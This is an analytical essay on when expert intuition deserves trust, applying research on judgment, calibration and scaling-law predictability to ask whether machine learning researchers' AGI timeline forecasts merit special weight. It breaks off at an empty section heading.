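# When Machine Learning Researchers' Intuition About AI Progress Can Be Trusted

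## When expert intuition can be trusted

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Its researchers build most of today's AI systems, so people tend to ask them where AI is heading, including when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though each survey words the definition differently. AI researchers often expect it sooner than superforecasters do. Superforecasters are generalists who made unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within about a year, and they need not know much about how AI systems work. Does the researchers' hands-on experience make their earlier dates more credible?

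Most of that experience is with training runs. A training run fits a model to data once, and can last minutes or months. Researchers usually then score the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks for comparing models. Before a big run, they may consult a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. Someone who has done this for ten years has seen many runs go well or badly, and may well have good hunches about the next one. The same person's hunch about AGI may feel much the same, but that alone does not make it equally good.

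Psychologists have studied the general version of this problem for decades, and they agree more than one might expect. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in judgment exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out those conditions clearly. Gary Klein had spent much of his career documenting experts whose snap judgments worked, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his on experiments in which intuition went wrong. They expected to disagree on many points but mostly agreed. Their article reviews earlier studies, including their own, and contains no new experiment, so its authority rests on those studies and, to a small extent, on the agreement of two researchers with opposite leanings.

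### Intuition as recognition

The two start from a definition by the psychologist Herbert Simon. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, Simon (1992) imagines a gourmet cook who is asked how long a dish stays in the oven. She answers at once, then adds that she has no systematic rule for such things, only intuition and experience. Simon thinks her remark sums up the scientific theory of intuition. A cue in the situation brings up information that she stored in memory, and that information is the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he writes. People know a friend's face in the same way, without being able to list the features they recognize it by.

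He also suggests that an expert's memory works like a large collection of if-then rules. When a doctor notices certain symptoms, a diagnosis comes to mind, which then triggers another rule that brings up the likely course of the disease and its treatments. Experts also use deliberate analysis. A chess master looks ahead at length in a tournament, but when playing several weaker opponents at once, the master relies almost entirely on recognition and plays only slightly worse.

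Klein found something similar among fireground commanders, the officers who direct firefighting crews. In a 1986 study, he and two colleagues found that commanders under time pressure usually considered one course of action, rather than comparing two as the researchers had expected. The commanders imagined carrying it out and went ahead if it seemed to work. If it had a flaw, they adjusted it, and they turned to another idea only when they couldn't fix it. This method depends on the first idea usually being decent, which in turn depends on the patterns the commander has learned. William Chase and Simon estimated that a chess master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take even strong players about a decade of serious play to learn.

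If intuition is recognition, expert hunches are not mysterious, but they work only in situations the expert has met before or ones similar enough to them.

### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

Kahneman and Klein set two requirements for skilled intuition, by which they mean a judgment that comes to mind unprompted because the expert recognises a pattern learned from experience. First, the environment must contain valid cues, which are observable signs that reliably go with a later outcome, whether or not the expert can name them. An environment with stable relations between cues and outcomes is called a high-validity environment. Second, the expert must have an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, which means long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback on how their judgments turned out.

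A fireground commander works in a regular environment and has the chance to learn its patterns. Buildings obey physics, so one that is about to collapse very likely shows early signs, and a commander who misreads them soon finds out. Over the years he sees many fires and thinks and talks through many more. His skill still has limits. Kahneman and Klein mention crews who faced a skyscraper fire in which the heat shielding around the building's supports was unexpectedly damaged. The building still obeyed physics, but the crews had never had a chance to learn that pattern.

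The neonatal nurse is a better example than the commander, because researchers identified the cues nurses used, while the existence of good cues for the commander is mostly a sensible presumption. Some nurses in intensive care could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter asked them to go back over specific incidents and pieced together a range of signs and patterns. Some of these had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and another colleague then confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and wrote a training programme for new staff.

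Stock pickers get plenty of practice, and because prices move all day, their feedback is fast and numerical. But they have little to learn from it, because if public information showed that a share was about to rise, traders would already have bought it and pushed up the price. Feedback alone is not enough to produce expertise, just as twenty years of prompt, exact feedback on coin flips would not make someone an expert at predicting them.

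Long-range political forecasters lack both requirements, or at least badly lack one. Philip Tetlock collected experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events, and about fifteen years after he began, it was clear that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. As a thought experiment, they imagine that the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have gone very differently, but nobody can say how.

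The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Experts and newspaper readers would also perform equally well if valid cues existed but neither group had had enough feedback to learn them, and long-range forecasters get very little feedback. Another method might still find weak cues that people have had no chance to learn, whereas no method helps if there are no cues. Kahneman and Klein themselves acknowledge that simple statistical rules can beat human judges in low-validity settings. A poor record among experts therefore does not by itself show which of the two requirements was not met.

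An environment can be high-validity even when chance affects its outcomes. Kahneman and Klein count poker and bridge as high-validity because a skilled player reliably picks out favourable bets, even though any one of them can lose. Suppose a player finds even-money bets that win 60% of the time. After ten such bets, she still has about one chance in six of being behind. After a thousand, at one dollar a bet, she can expect to be about $200 up, give or take $30 or so, and is almost certain to be ahead. The noisier the outcomes, the more of them an expert needs to see to learn the underlying regularity, which makes learning hard for anyone who judges rare events.

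### Feedback that misleads

Feedback can also be wrong. The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the term "wicked environment" for a setting where people learn wrong intuitions from misleading feedback. His example, borrowed from Lewis Thomas, is an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient on the ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he did not wash his hands between patients. The patients he had picked out then fell ill. He got frequent, clear feedback that seemed to confirm his hunches, but the patients were falling ill because his examinations were spreading the disease.

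Larrick and Feiler use "wicked" more loosely, for feedback that is distorted, ambiguous or merely late. The narrower meaning is more useful because misleading feedback makes an expert wrong and increasingly confident, while late feedback only leaves him ignorant. Misleading feedback can also be less dramatic than in the typhoid case. Hiring managers learn how the people they hire perform but not how the rejected candidates would have performed, so they cannot tell whether the qualities they select for make any difference. Emergency physicians see a skewed sample of their results because only some patients come back. Researchers who run only the experiments they already believe in would have the same problem.

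Even decent conditions do not guarantee skill. Kahneman and Klein cite the baseball scouts in Michael Lewis's book *Moneyball*, who had ample opportunity to learn but still gave too much weight to things like a player's appearance. This is slightly at odds with Kahneman and Klein's statement elsewhere that valid cues and good feedback will eventually produce skill in people with enough talent. Perhaps the scouts needed more time, or their feedback was worse than it looked. Either way, if a task fails the two requirements, that is strong evidence against trusting someone's intuition about it, but even if it meets them, somebody still has to check the results.

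### Which tasks produce real experts

Before Kahneman and Klein, the psychologist James Shanteau noticed that decision researchers had found experts' decisions flawed, while cognitive scientists had found experts competent. In *Competence in experts* (1992), he suggested that the two groups disagreed because they had studied different jobs. Decision researchers looked mainly at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists looked mainly at people who work in static domains, such as physicists. In his theory, an expert's competence depends on knowledge, psychological traits, cognitive skills, decision strategies and a suitable task. He thought earlier research had neglected the task.

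Shanteau's review of professions supports this fairly well. He found evidence of real expertise among groups such as grain inspectors, test pilots, astronomers and livestock judges, while experienced stockbrokers, court judges, intelligence analysts and college admissions officers performed poorly. Admissions officers do worse than grain inspectors because their task is harder to learn from, not because they are less intelligent or diligent. Shanteau listed ten features that separate the two kinds of task.

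| Aspect of the task | Favours real expertise | Works against it |
|---|---|---|
| What the expert looks at | Holds still | Keeps changing |
| What the decision concerns | Things | Behaviour |
| Experts' view of what they are looking at | They agree | They disagree |
| Predictability of the problem | Higher | Lower |
| Attitude to mistakes | People expect some | People expect few |
| Repetition | Similar tasks recur | Each task is unique |
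| Feedback | Available | Unavailable |
| Analysis | Objective methods exist | Subjective only |
| Structure | The problem splits into parts | It does not split |
| Decision aids | Common | Rare |

The features overlap a good deal, so counting ticks in a column would be a mistake. Predictability, repetition and feedback restate Kahneman and Klein's two requirements, but some of the others add to them. For example, if a problem splits into parts, an expert can apply skill to the parts even when the whole is new.

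Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, reprinted the list and checked predictions of AI's arrival date against it. They found only one clearly favourable feature: people expect such predictions to contain errors. They also noted that an expert can give a task more of the favourable features, above all by breaking the problem down. Their finding that experts and non-experts predict similar dates for AI, which would suggest that expertise contributes nothing, is unreliable. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column. The column apparently recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, but the analysis treated it as a record of who was an expert. As a result, several people, including Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala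 accepted the correction, so the reported similarity is no evidence either way about researchers.

### Skill in one task and none in the next

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for real skill in some of a profession's tasks but not in others that look similar, and they believe it is the rule among professionals. An auditor may be good with "hard" data such as accounts receivable, the money that customers owe a company, and much worse with "soft" data such as signs of fraud. A likely reason is that the books show whether customers paid, while fraudsters hide what they do, so an auditor who misses a fraud may never hear of it. The evidence for this much-used example is thin, since Kahneman and Klein took it from a personal communication with Shanteau and give no figures. Bonner (1990), in *Experience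 Effects in Auditing*, divides a single audit judgment into several components, such as choosing which cues to attend to. Task-specific knowledge may help experienced auditors with some of these components more than with others.

Finance offers a firmer example. Larrick and Feiler point out that valuing a company's shares is a fairly predictable task. Analysts look at earnings, research spending, competition and market growth, and a simple rule (adjusting the company's price-to-earnings ratio to match the market's current ratio) gives the best estimate. Predicting how the price will change from there is close to impossible, for the same reason that stock picking fails. Sports betting is similar. Experts set point spreads, the expected margins of victory, that match real margins well over many games, but they cannot reliably predict which team will beat the spread. In both fields, the predictable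 and unpredictable tasks involve the same experts, data and vocabulary, and differ only in the question being asked.

Kahneman and Klein had different examples of fractionation in mind. Klein was thinking of people who keep doing one task and run into an unfamiliar situation, such as a doctor with a patient whose symptoms fit no known category. Good experts often sense that something is off and slow down. Kahneman was thinking of professionals who take knowledge that serves them well for one purpose and use it for another. A researcher who turns from guessing the result of next week's training run to guessing the year of AGI fits Kahneman's example. The models, graphs and jargon are all familiar, so the researcher, unlike Klein's doctor, may not sense that anything is off.

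### Why confidence is a poor guide

People usually cannot feel the difference between a skilled intuition and a lucky or lazy one. Rough mental shortcuts and real skill both bring a single answer to mind, with no sign of where it came from. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a graduating student who read fluently at the age of four. Asked to guess her grade average, most people immediately think of a figure about as impressive as her early reading. Early reading is a weak predictor of later grades, so the guess should be much closer to the average. People have answered an easier question, how precocious she was, without noticing the switch.

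People's confidence depends much more on how coherent their evidence is than on how good it is. Several weak facts that all repeat the same point produce strong conviction. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that people who can construct a simple and coherent story will feel confident even if it is poorly grounded. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure each time that he could predict how the candidate would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but his feeling of certainty persisted, and he named it the illusion of validity.

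Experts who succeed at short-term judgments can become overconfident about long-term ones. Finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts may get plenty of feedback that supports their confidence, but most of it concerns the near future. Feedback on their long-term failures is late, rare and open to dispute, so almost nothing corrects their overconfidence. Success that comes from luck can have the same effect. In the interview, Kahneman said that leaders don't need a great deal of success to become overconfident, and that some build a great reputation by taking risks that reasonable people would have refused.

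The main evidence to the contrary comes from Klein, who found that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refuse to judge matters outside their competence. A structural engineer, for example, knows to refer questions about other materials to someone who works with them. Kahneman and Klein suggest that standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error teach people where their expertise ends. Machine learning researchers have some of this in their daily work, since a bad guess about an experiment wastes their time and computing power. It is less clear whether this makes them modest about AGI. Engineers can defer to a specialist who knows more, but nobody has seen AGI arrive, so researchers have no such specialist to ask.

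Kahneman and Klein recommend judging an expert's intuition by the environment and the person's history of learning in it, rather than by the person's confidence. One can also score any forecasts that have already resolved.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A person is well calibrated if things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90% confident in their predictions, they are typically right only about 70% of the time. But in a 1977 study by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, when meteorologists gave rain a 90% chance, it rained 90% of the time. Meteorologists make such predictions every day and learn within 24 hours whether they were right.

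A useful forecaster needs discrimination as well as good calibration. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. Someone who knows that it rains on three days in ten can say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but this forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

The Brier score takes in both. For each forecast, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so 0 is perfect and lower is better:

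Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Suppose a laboratory runs ten experiments and five succeed. Ana gives each one a 50% chance of success, so her score, the average of her squared errors, is 0.25. Ben says 80% for five experiments, of which four succeed, and 20% for the other five, of which one succeeds. He is off by 0.2 eight times and by 0.8 twice, so he scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Carla sorts the experiments exactly as Ben does but says 100% and 0%. She is exactly right eight times and completely wrong twice, so she scores 0.20.

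When forecasts are grouped by stated probability, the Brier score equals the built-in uncertainty of the questions, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for discrimination. The uncertainty here is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The credit is the average squared difference between each group's success rate and the overall rate, which is (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09 for both Ben and Carla. The penalty is the average squared difference between each group's stated probability and its success rate. Ben's penalty is zero. Carla's is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, because the things she called certain happened 80% of the time.

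Carla's overconfidence is the problem to watch for in specialists. She knows as much as Ben about which experiments will work, but overconfidence removes almost half the benefit. If her sorting had been weaker, with three successes among the five experiments she favoured and two among the rest, she would have scored 0.40, much worse than Ana, who knew nothing about any individual experiment. So a researcher can have inside knowledge and still give worse probabilities than an outsider who sticks to the base rate. We can see this from the scores only after the outcomes are known, which for a forecast of AGI by 2040 means when AGI arrives or 2040 ends.

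## The argument that experience with training runs does not reach AGI forecasts

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI, so any verdict on researchers' dates has to rest on how they could have learned to make good ones. The sceptic's argument applies the two conditions for skilled intuition to training runs and to long-range forecasts:

1. Intuition deserves trust only where the environment contains valid cues and the expert has had an adequate opportunity to learn them.
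2. Training runs meet both conditions.
3. Forecasts of AI capabilities several years ahead do not.
4. Skill at judging training runs does not carry over to those forecasts.

Therefore, experience with training runs gives researchers' AGI dates no special authority.

Premise 2 is a concession to the researchers. If they could not predict their own experiments, they would have less skill to apply to AGI forecasts, and the conclusion would be better supported.

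Premises 1 and 3 are not enough to establish the conclusion, because people can sometimes use a skill on tasks other than the one they learned it on. A cook who has roasted beef for years can probably time a leg of lamb at the first attempt, since the cues are much the same. Researchers can say that AGI will itself come out of training runs, so a feel for what makes runs succeed is partly a feel for how far away AGI is. Premise 4 is that this is false, and someone who accepts the rest of the argument can still reject the conclusion by rejecting premise 4.

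The conclusion is also fairly modest. If a researcher predicts AGI in 2031 and a superforecaster predicts 2047, the argument removes one reason to prefer the researcher's date. It doesn't favor the superforecaster's, since the superforecaster has had no feedback on AGI forecasts either. It also doesn't show that 2031 is wrong, because an untrained hunch can be right, and a wrong one can be too late as easily as too early. The argument concerns only what researchers have learned from experience. Someone at a leading laboratory may know how well an unreleased model performs, and that information is useful even if the person's hunches are poor.

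### Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, argued for something close to premises 1 and 3, though they did not discuss training runs. They compared the task of dating human-level AI with Shanteau's list of features and concluded that experts should be bad at it, mainly because most of them would never get any feedback. They were unsure how to score some features, such as whether a prediction about AI concerns a thing or its behaviour. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a discussion guide on forecasting AI, points out that the list does not show how inaccurate predicted dates for AI are in absolute terms, or how much harder AI is to predict than other things.

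Armstrong and Sotala then looked at actual predictions. Two researchers had searched the literature on behalf of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. They found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong converted each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range.

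The predicted dates varied widely, with some experts fifty years apart. Armstrong and colleagues later calculated a standard deviation of 26 years, even after leaving out dates beyond 2100. More than a third of the predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. The data did not support a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

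The spreadsheet error that spoiled their comparison of experts with non-experts did not affect these findings. After Grace found the error, Armstrong sorted the predictions again by occupation. People working specifically on AGI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned version of the collection that also separates the groups. It has 65 predictions left after removing duplicates and survey averages, among other things. The dates below are medians for statements made since 2000. Each statement's date is the first year in which it implies that human-level AI is more likely than not.

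| Group | People | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |

So researchers do seem to differ from outsiders, though the groups are tiny. But this difference is little evidence that the researchers are right. The 18-year gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers is also a problem for trusting researchers' forecasts, since both groups work on AI. Perhaps AGI researchers know something the others don't. But people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to choose it as a career, in which case their early forecasts came before their experience. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* lists this as one of two plausible reasons for a bias towards early dates, the other being that optimistic predictions are more likely to get published. AI Impacts still guesses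 that AI predictions may be fairly informative.

The wide spread of dates is the best evidence in the collection that being an expert is not enough to make a date reliable, since two dates fifty years apart can't both be nearly right. Some of the spread comes from the method, though. AI Impacts notes that Armstrong's midpoints would put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, which the speakers probably did not intend.

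Armstrong and Sotala's comparison with past failures is weaker. They found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like the rest, and suggested that recent predictions might suffer from the same errors. But the failed group could include only predictions with dates before 2012. Somebody who said in 1990 that AI would arrive in 2060 may have reasoned just as badly, but would not be counted in that group.

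### Muehlhauser's version

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, drew on the same psychology in MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013). He repeated a line he had written with Anna Salamon, that a gut feeling about when AI will arrive "is probably wrong". The argument does not support a claim that strong. A guess at an exact year is probably wrong whoever makes it, because there are so many years to choose from. A vaguer hunch, such as "before 2050", may well be right, and lack of feedback only means that the person's confidence in it is not a reason to believe it.

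Muehlhauser's practical advice was more careful. He thought it unreasonable to be 70% confident either that AI was less than 30 years away or that it was more than 100 years away. This limit still allows very different forecasts, such as a 65% chance of AI by 2043 or a 65% chance of AI after 2113. Muehlhauser admitted that he had not spelled out his reasoning. The 70% limit does not follow from the psychology, because even if researchers' hunches can't justify confidence, other evidence might, including evidence that appeared after 2013.

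He also mentioned a group of experts who had done well. In a 1972 survey of British and American computer scientists, the most common answer to when computers would show adult human intelligence was "more than 50 years". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, reports that 42% chose that answer, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 27% chose 20 years or less. Fifty years later no such computer existed, so the largest group was right. But nearly six in ten were wrong, and "more than 50 years" covers any date from 2023 onward.

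By 2016 Muehlhauser had become wary of drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in the collected predictions, because about 70% of the 65 in the cleaned version came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom a single interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012. In a companion study, Muehlhauser (2016) suggested that what machines will be able to do is probably easier to forecast than how they will do it, because there are stronger incentives to reach a capability than to reach it in a particular way. If he is right, researchers' detailed knowledge of current methods may matter less for long-range forecasts than one would expect.

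### Simon's twenty-year forecast

Herbert Simon, who explained intuition as recognition, also made one of the most famous failed forecasts in AI. He wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser traces the forecast to a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations, though people usually date it to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book.

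Simon was writing about a field he had helped to create. He had built a program with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw that proved mathematical theorems, and it gave them quick feedback because it either found a proof or failed. In a 1957 talk written with Newell, he had already predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics found beautiful. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the talk and notes that a computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997, thirty years late.

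Simon's twenty-year forecast was about as strong as it sounds. Muehlhauser doubts that it was about human-level AI, because in the same essay Simon expected people to keep many kinds of work. But Simon expected this for economic reasons, as Langlois (2002) explains in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. Suppose computers are a hundred times faster than executives at making investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances. A company will then give the investment decisions to computers and leave the grievances to executives, even though computers are better at both. So people could keep their jobs even if machines could do everything. Simon also wrote that it would be surprising if machines had not matched the brain's problem-solving within a decade.

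Simon was skilled at building programs and still misjudged when AI would arrive, but his forecast is weaker evidence for premise 4 than it looks. He had worked with such programs for only a few years, so he had not had the long practice that the conditions require. People also remember his forecast because it failed, while hardly anyone quotes Claude Shannon, another founder of the field, who wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". At most, the two cases together show that early, hands-on experience with computers did not lead experts to the same view.

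Understanding intuition does not seem to have made Simon more doubtful of his own forecasts either. Langlois reports that in a 1994 interview, two years after his paper on intuition, Simon said all his predictions had come true except the one about chess, which was off by only a factor of four. Many people would dispute that. Critics disagree about whether a computer has written music of real aesthetic value, for example, so a forecaster can still judge that prediction in his own favour decades later.

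Simon would probably have denied that he had merely guessed. In an email about the 1957 predictions, Simon (1998) advised a colleague to read the entire article to understand why he and Newell had made them. The article's reasons were the programs that already existed and the speed of research. If Simon reasoned his way to his dates, the conditions for trusting intuition may not apply to him.

### Gut dates, models and mixtures

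The argument has a gap, because premise 1 is about intuition while the conclusion is about dates, and people can forecast a date without relying on intuition. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead without having practised at that range, because they calculate it from a well-tested theory, and others can check the calculation.

A gut date is the year that comes to mind when a survey asks a researcher about AGI, such as 2035. It comes with no reasoning to check, so a reader can only assess the researcher. The date deserves trust only if the researcher learned in an environment that meets both conditions or has a good record on similar forecasts that have already resolved.

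A fully reasoned model does not depend on its author's experience, so it should be just as convincing if an unknown student wrote it. It does need evidence for its assumptions. Muehlhauser argued that extrapolating a trend to AGI requires a measure on which progress is predictable and on which reaching a certain level reliably means that AGI has arrived. In 2013, he knew of no measure that met both requirements. A good model should also make predictions about the next year or two, so that people can tell early if it is going wrong.

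Simon made a forecast of this more reasoned kind in his 1960 essay. He used the economics of comparative advantage to predict that machines would take over well-defined tasks and leave people with flexible ones such as maintenance, design and personal service. Langlois judged in 2002 that this forecast had held up remarkably well, unlike Simon's dates for AI. Langlois was building his own theory on Simon's, so he had reason to judge the forecast favorably. It is also easier to predict which jobs machines will take first than when they will take them. Still, Simon did better when he reasoned from a general principle than when he judged how fast his own field was moving.

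Most serious AGI forecasts mix a model with intuition. Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, and a researcher believes that AGI needs a thousand times as much as a dollar buys today. That takes about ten doublings, or 20 years. If AGI needs a million times as much, it takes about twenty doublings, or 40 years. Anyone can check the doubling time against past prices, but the thousandfold figure is the researcher's guess. Armstrong and colleagues make the same point about forecasts that use Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. They note that one still has to trust the expert's opinion that a given amount of computing power will lead to AI. Ordinary evidence can support the trend, but trusting the guessed threshold requires the same justification as trusting a date chosen by intuition, so the four premises apply to it in full.

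Such a forecast can also assume, without saying so, that no new ideas are necessary. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, from insight. People predict grind fairly well, since project managers see many projects finish. Insight is much harder to predict. In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert reportedly told an audience that they would all live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see Fermat's last theorem proved, and that none would see a proof that 2 to the power √2 is transcendental. The transcendence proof came first, within a few years. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem only in 1994, when the Riemann hypothesis was still open. A forecast that assumes grind will be enough to reach AGI therefore has to show that no further insight is needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that this step was often missing.

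Breaking the problem into parts helps, but the forecast still relies on intuition. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, divided the subject sensibly, and its organisers knew first-hand what computers could do. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate available, and that it was badly wrong. They suspect that the organisers were used to solving hard problems with simple models and assumed these problems were similar. They inferred this from the text of the proposal and admit that such inferences are partly subjective. If they are right, the plan relied on an unstated feeling that the problems were familiar.

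So you can't tell how somebody reached a date just by checking whether they gave reasons for it. The predictions that the misread spreadsheet column marked as resting on authority had much the same dates as the others, which is weak evidence for this. Grace suspects that whether people mention their reasons is fairly random. Ray Kurzweil, for example, gave much the same date whether or not he mentioned hardware trends. A better check is to ask a forecaster how the date would change if computing power grew half as fast. In the example above, 20 years should become 40. If the forecaster still says 20, they probably chose the date before they had the model.

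## How predictable machine learning experiments are

In the second premise, the sceptic grants that training runs have valid cues. This can be true even if no researcher has learned to read them. The most likely cues are a model's size and the results of smaller runs.

The best evidence that machine learning experiments are predictable concerns loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts data. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its loss is high when it gives the actual next piece a low probability. During training, loss usually drops fast at first and then more and more slowly, along a fairly smooth curve.

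### Scaling laws

The final losses of different runs also form a smooth curve. If researchers train a series of models by the same method, with more computation each time, the losses tend to follow a power law:

L(C) = E + A / C^α

C is the amount of computation, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate E, A and α from small runs. The same form works with the model's size or the amount of training data in place of C.

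*How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) gives a law of this kind for models that generate video of driving. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, in millions:

L(N) = 0.0596 + 0.1042 / N^0.2126

For a model with 134.9 million parameters, N^0.2126 is about 2.84, so the second term is 0.0367 and the predicted loss is 0.0963. For 447.3 million parameters, the second term falls to 0.0285 and the predicted loss to 0.0881. That model's measured loss was 0.0886, about half a percent higher than predicted. Making the model ten times larger removes about 39% of the loss above the floor, so each further tenfold increase reduces the loss by less than the one before.

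The fit apparently included models of this size, so the match shows that the curve has the right shape but doesn't test its predictions. A fairer test is to fit the law first and then train the larger model. Marin, an open research project, did this with a series of language models called Delphi. According to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's description of one of the models, the project registered a forecast before a run of 10²³ FLOPs. The final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, which took about 1/300 of the run's computation. *ArchSpace* (2026) also fixed its laws before training larger language models, and the laws predicted those models' losses to within 0.5%. Outside language modelling, a law for particle physics models in *Predict before you train* (2026) predicted the losses of five new models to within 1%. These were trained with up to 113 times the computation of any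 run in the fit.

These errors are small, but loss falls so slowly with computation that a small difference in loss can matter a lot. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, point out that a 2% change in a language model's loss can correspond to a 40% change in computation. At that rate, a 0.2% error in loss corresponds to about 4% of the computation, and a 1% error to about 20%.

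### When extrapolation goes wrong

Forecasts as good as Delphi's may not be typical, since a team has more reason to publicise a successful forecast than a failed one. Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of formula. On one public series of language models, *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) found that a formula without the floor E predicted losses that were much too low for the larger models. Adding the floor cut the average error from about 22% to 6%. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that even a standard formula with a floor, fitted to Delphi's small runs, missed the losses of seven larger runs by about eight times as much as Marin's own forecast did.

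Small runs may also leave the numbers in the formula uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for curves that matched each of four published series of runs at least as well as the standard fit. They then extended the curves to 300 times the computation of the largest run. The curves' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the series. Some of this difference arose because the standard fitting method stops short of the best fit. But in an artificial example, the estimates from two curves whose fit was within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75.

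One of the four series appears to be Delphi's own, so the ambiguity did not prevent a good forecast of loss. The curves are nearly flat at that distance, so a modest disagreement about loss corresponds to a huge one about computation. Predicting the loss a run will reach is therefore much easier than predicting how much computation it will take to reach a given loss, although both predictions come from the same curve.

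Much of the uncertainty comes from the floor, because small runs are far above it and contain little information about where it lies. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of law to separate samples of small runs. The curves agreed well near the data, but the estimated floors varied widely. Standard error bars can understate this uncertainty. In a simulation in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, 95% intervals around such forecasts contained the results at larger scales only 61% of the time.

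### Settings and seeds

Before a run, researchers choose its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model). Poor choices can hide a scaling law. Lourie and colleagues trained language models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many settings and kept the best result at each size. When they tried 4 combinations of settings per size, they could see no law, and with 16 they still could not estimate one. With 64 they could see the law, but it extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

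Small models are especially sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a handful of settings on a small model may therefore conclude that its results are erratic when the problem is poor tuning. A proper search is practical at this size, because a single run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

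Two training runs with otherwise identical settings give different results if they use different random seeds. The seed is a number that determines the model's starting values and the order of its training data. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained each billion-parameter model in *DataDecide* three times. For some training datasets, the standard deviation of scores between runs was up to 2 percentage points on most benchmarks.

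Suppose one dataset is better than another by 1 point, and both have that much noise. A researcher who trains one model on each will see the worse dataset win about 36% of the time. With three models on each, this still happens about 27% of the time. Detecting the difference reliably takes many runs. Small runs are cheap to repeat, but few teams can afford to repeat their largest run just to measure noise.

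### Do small runs pick the right large run?

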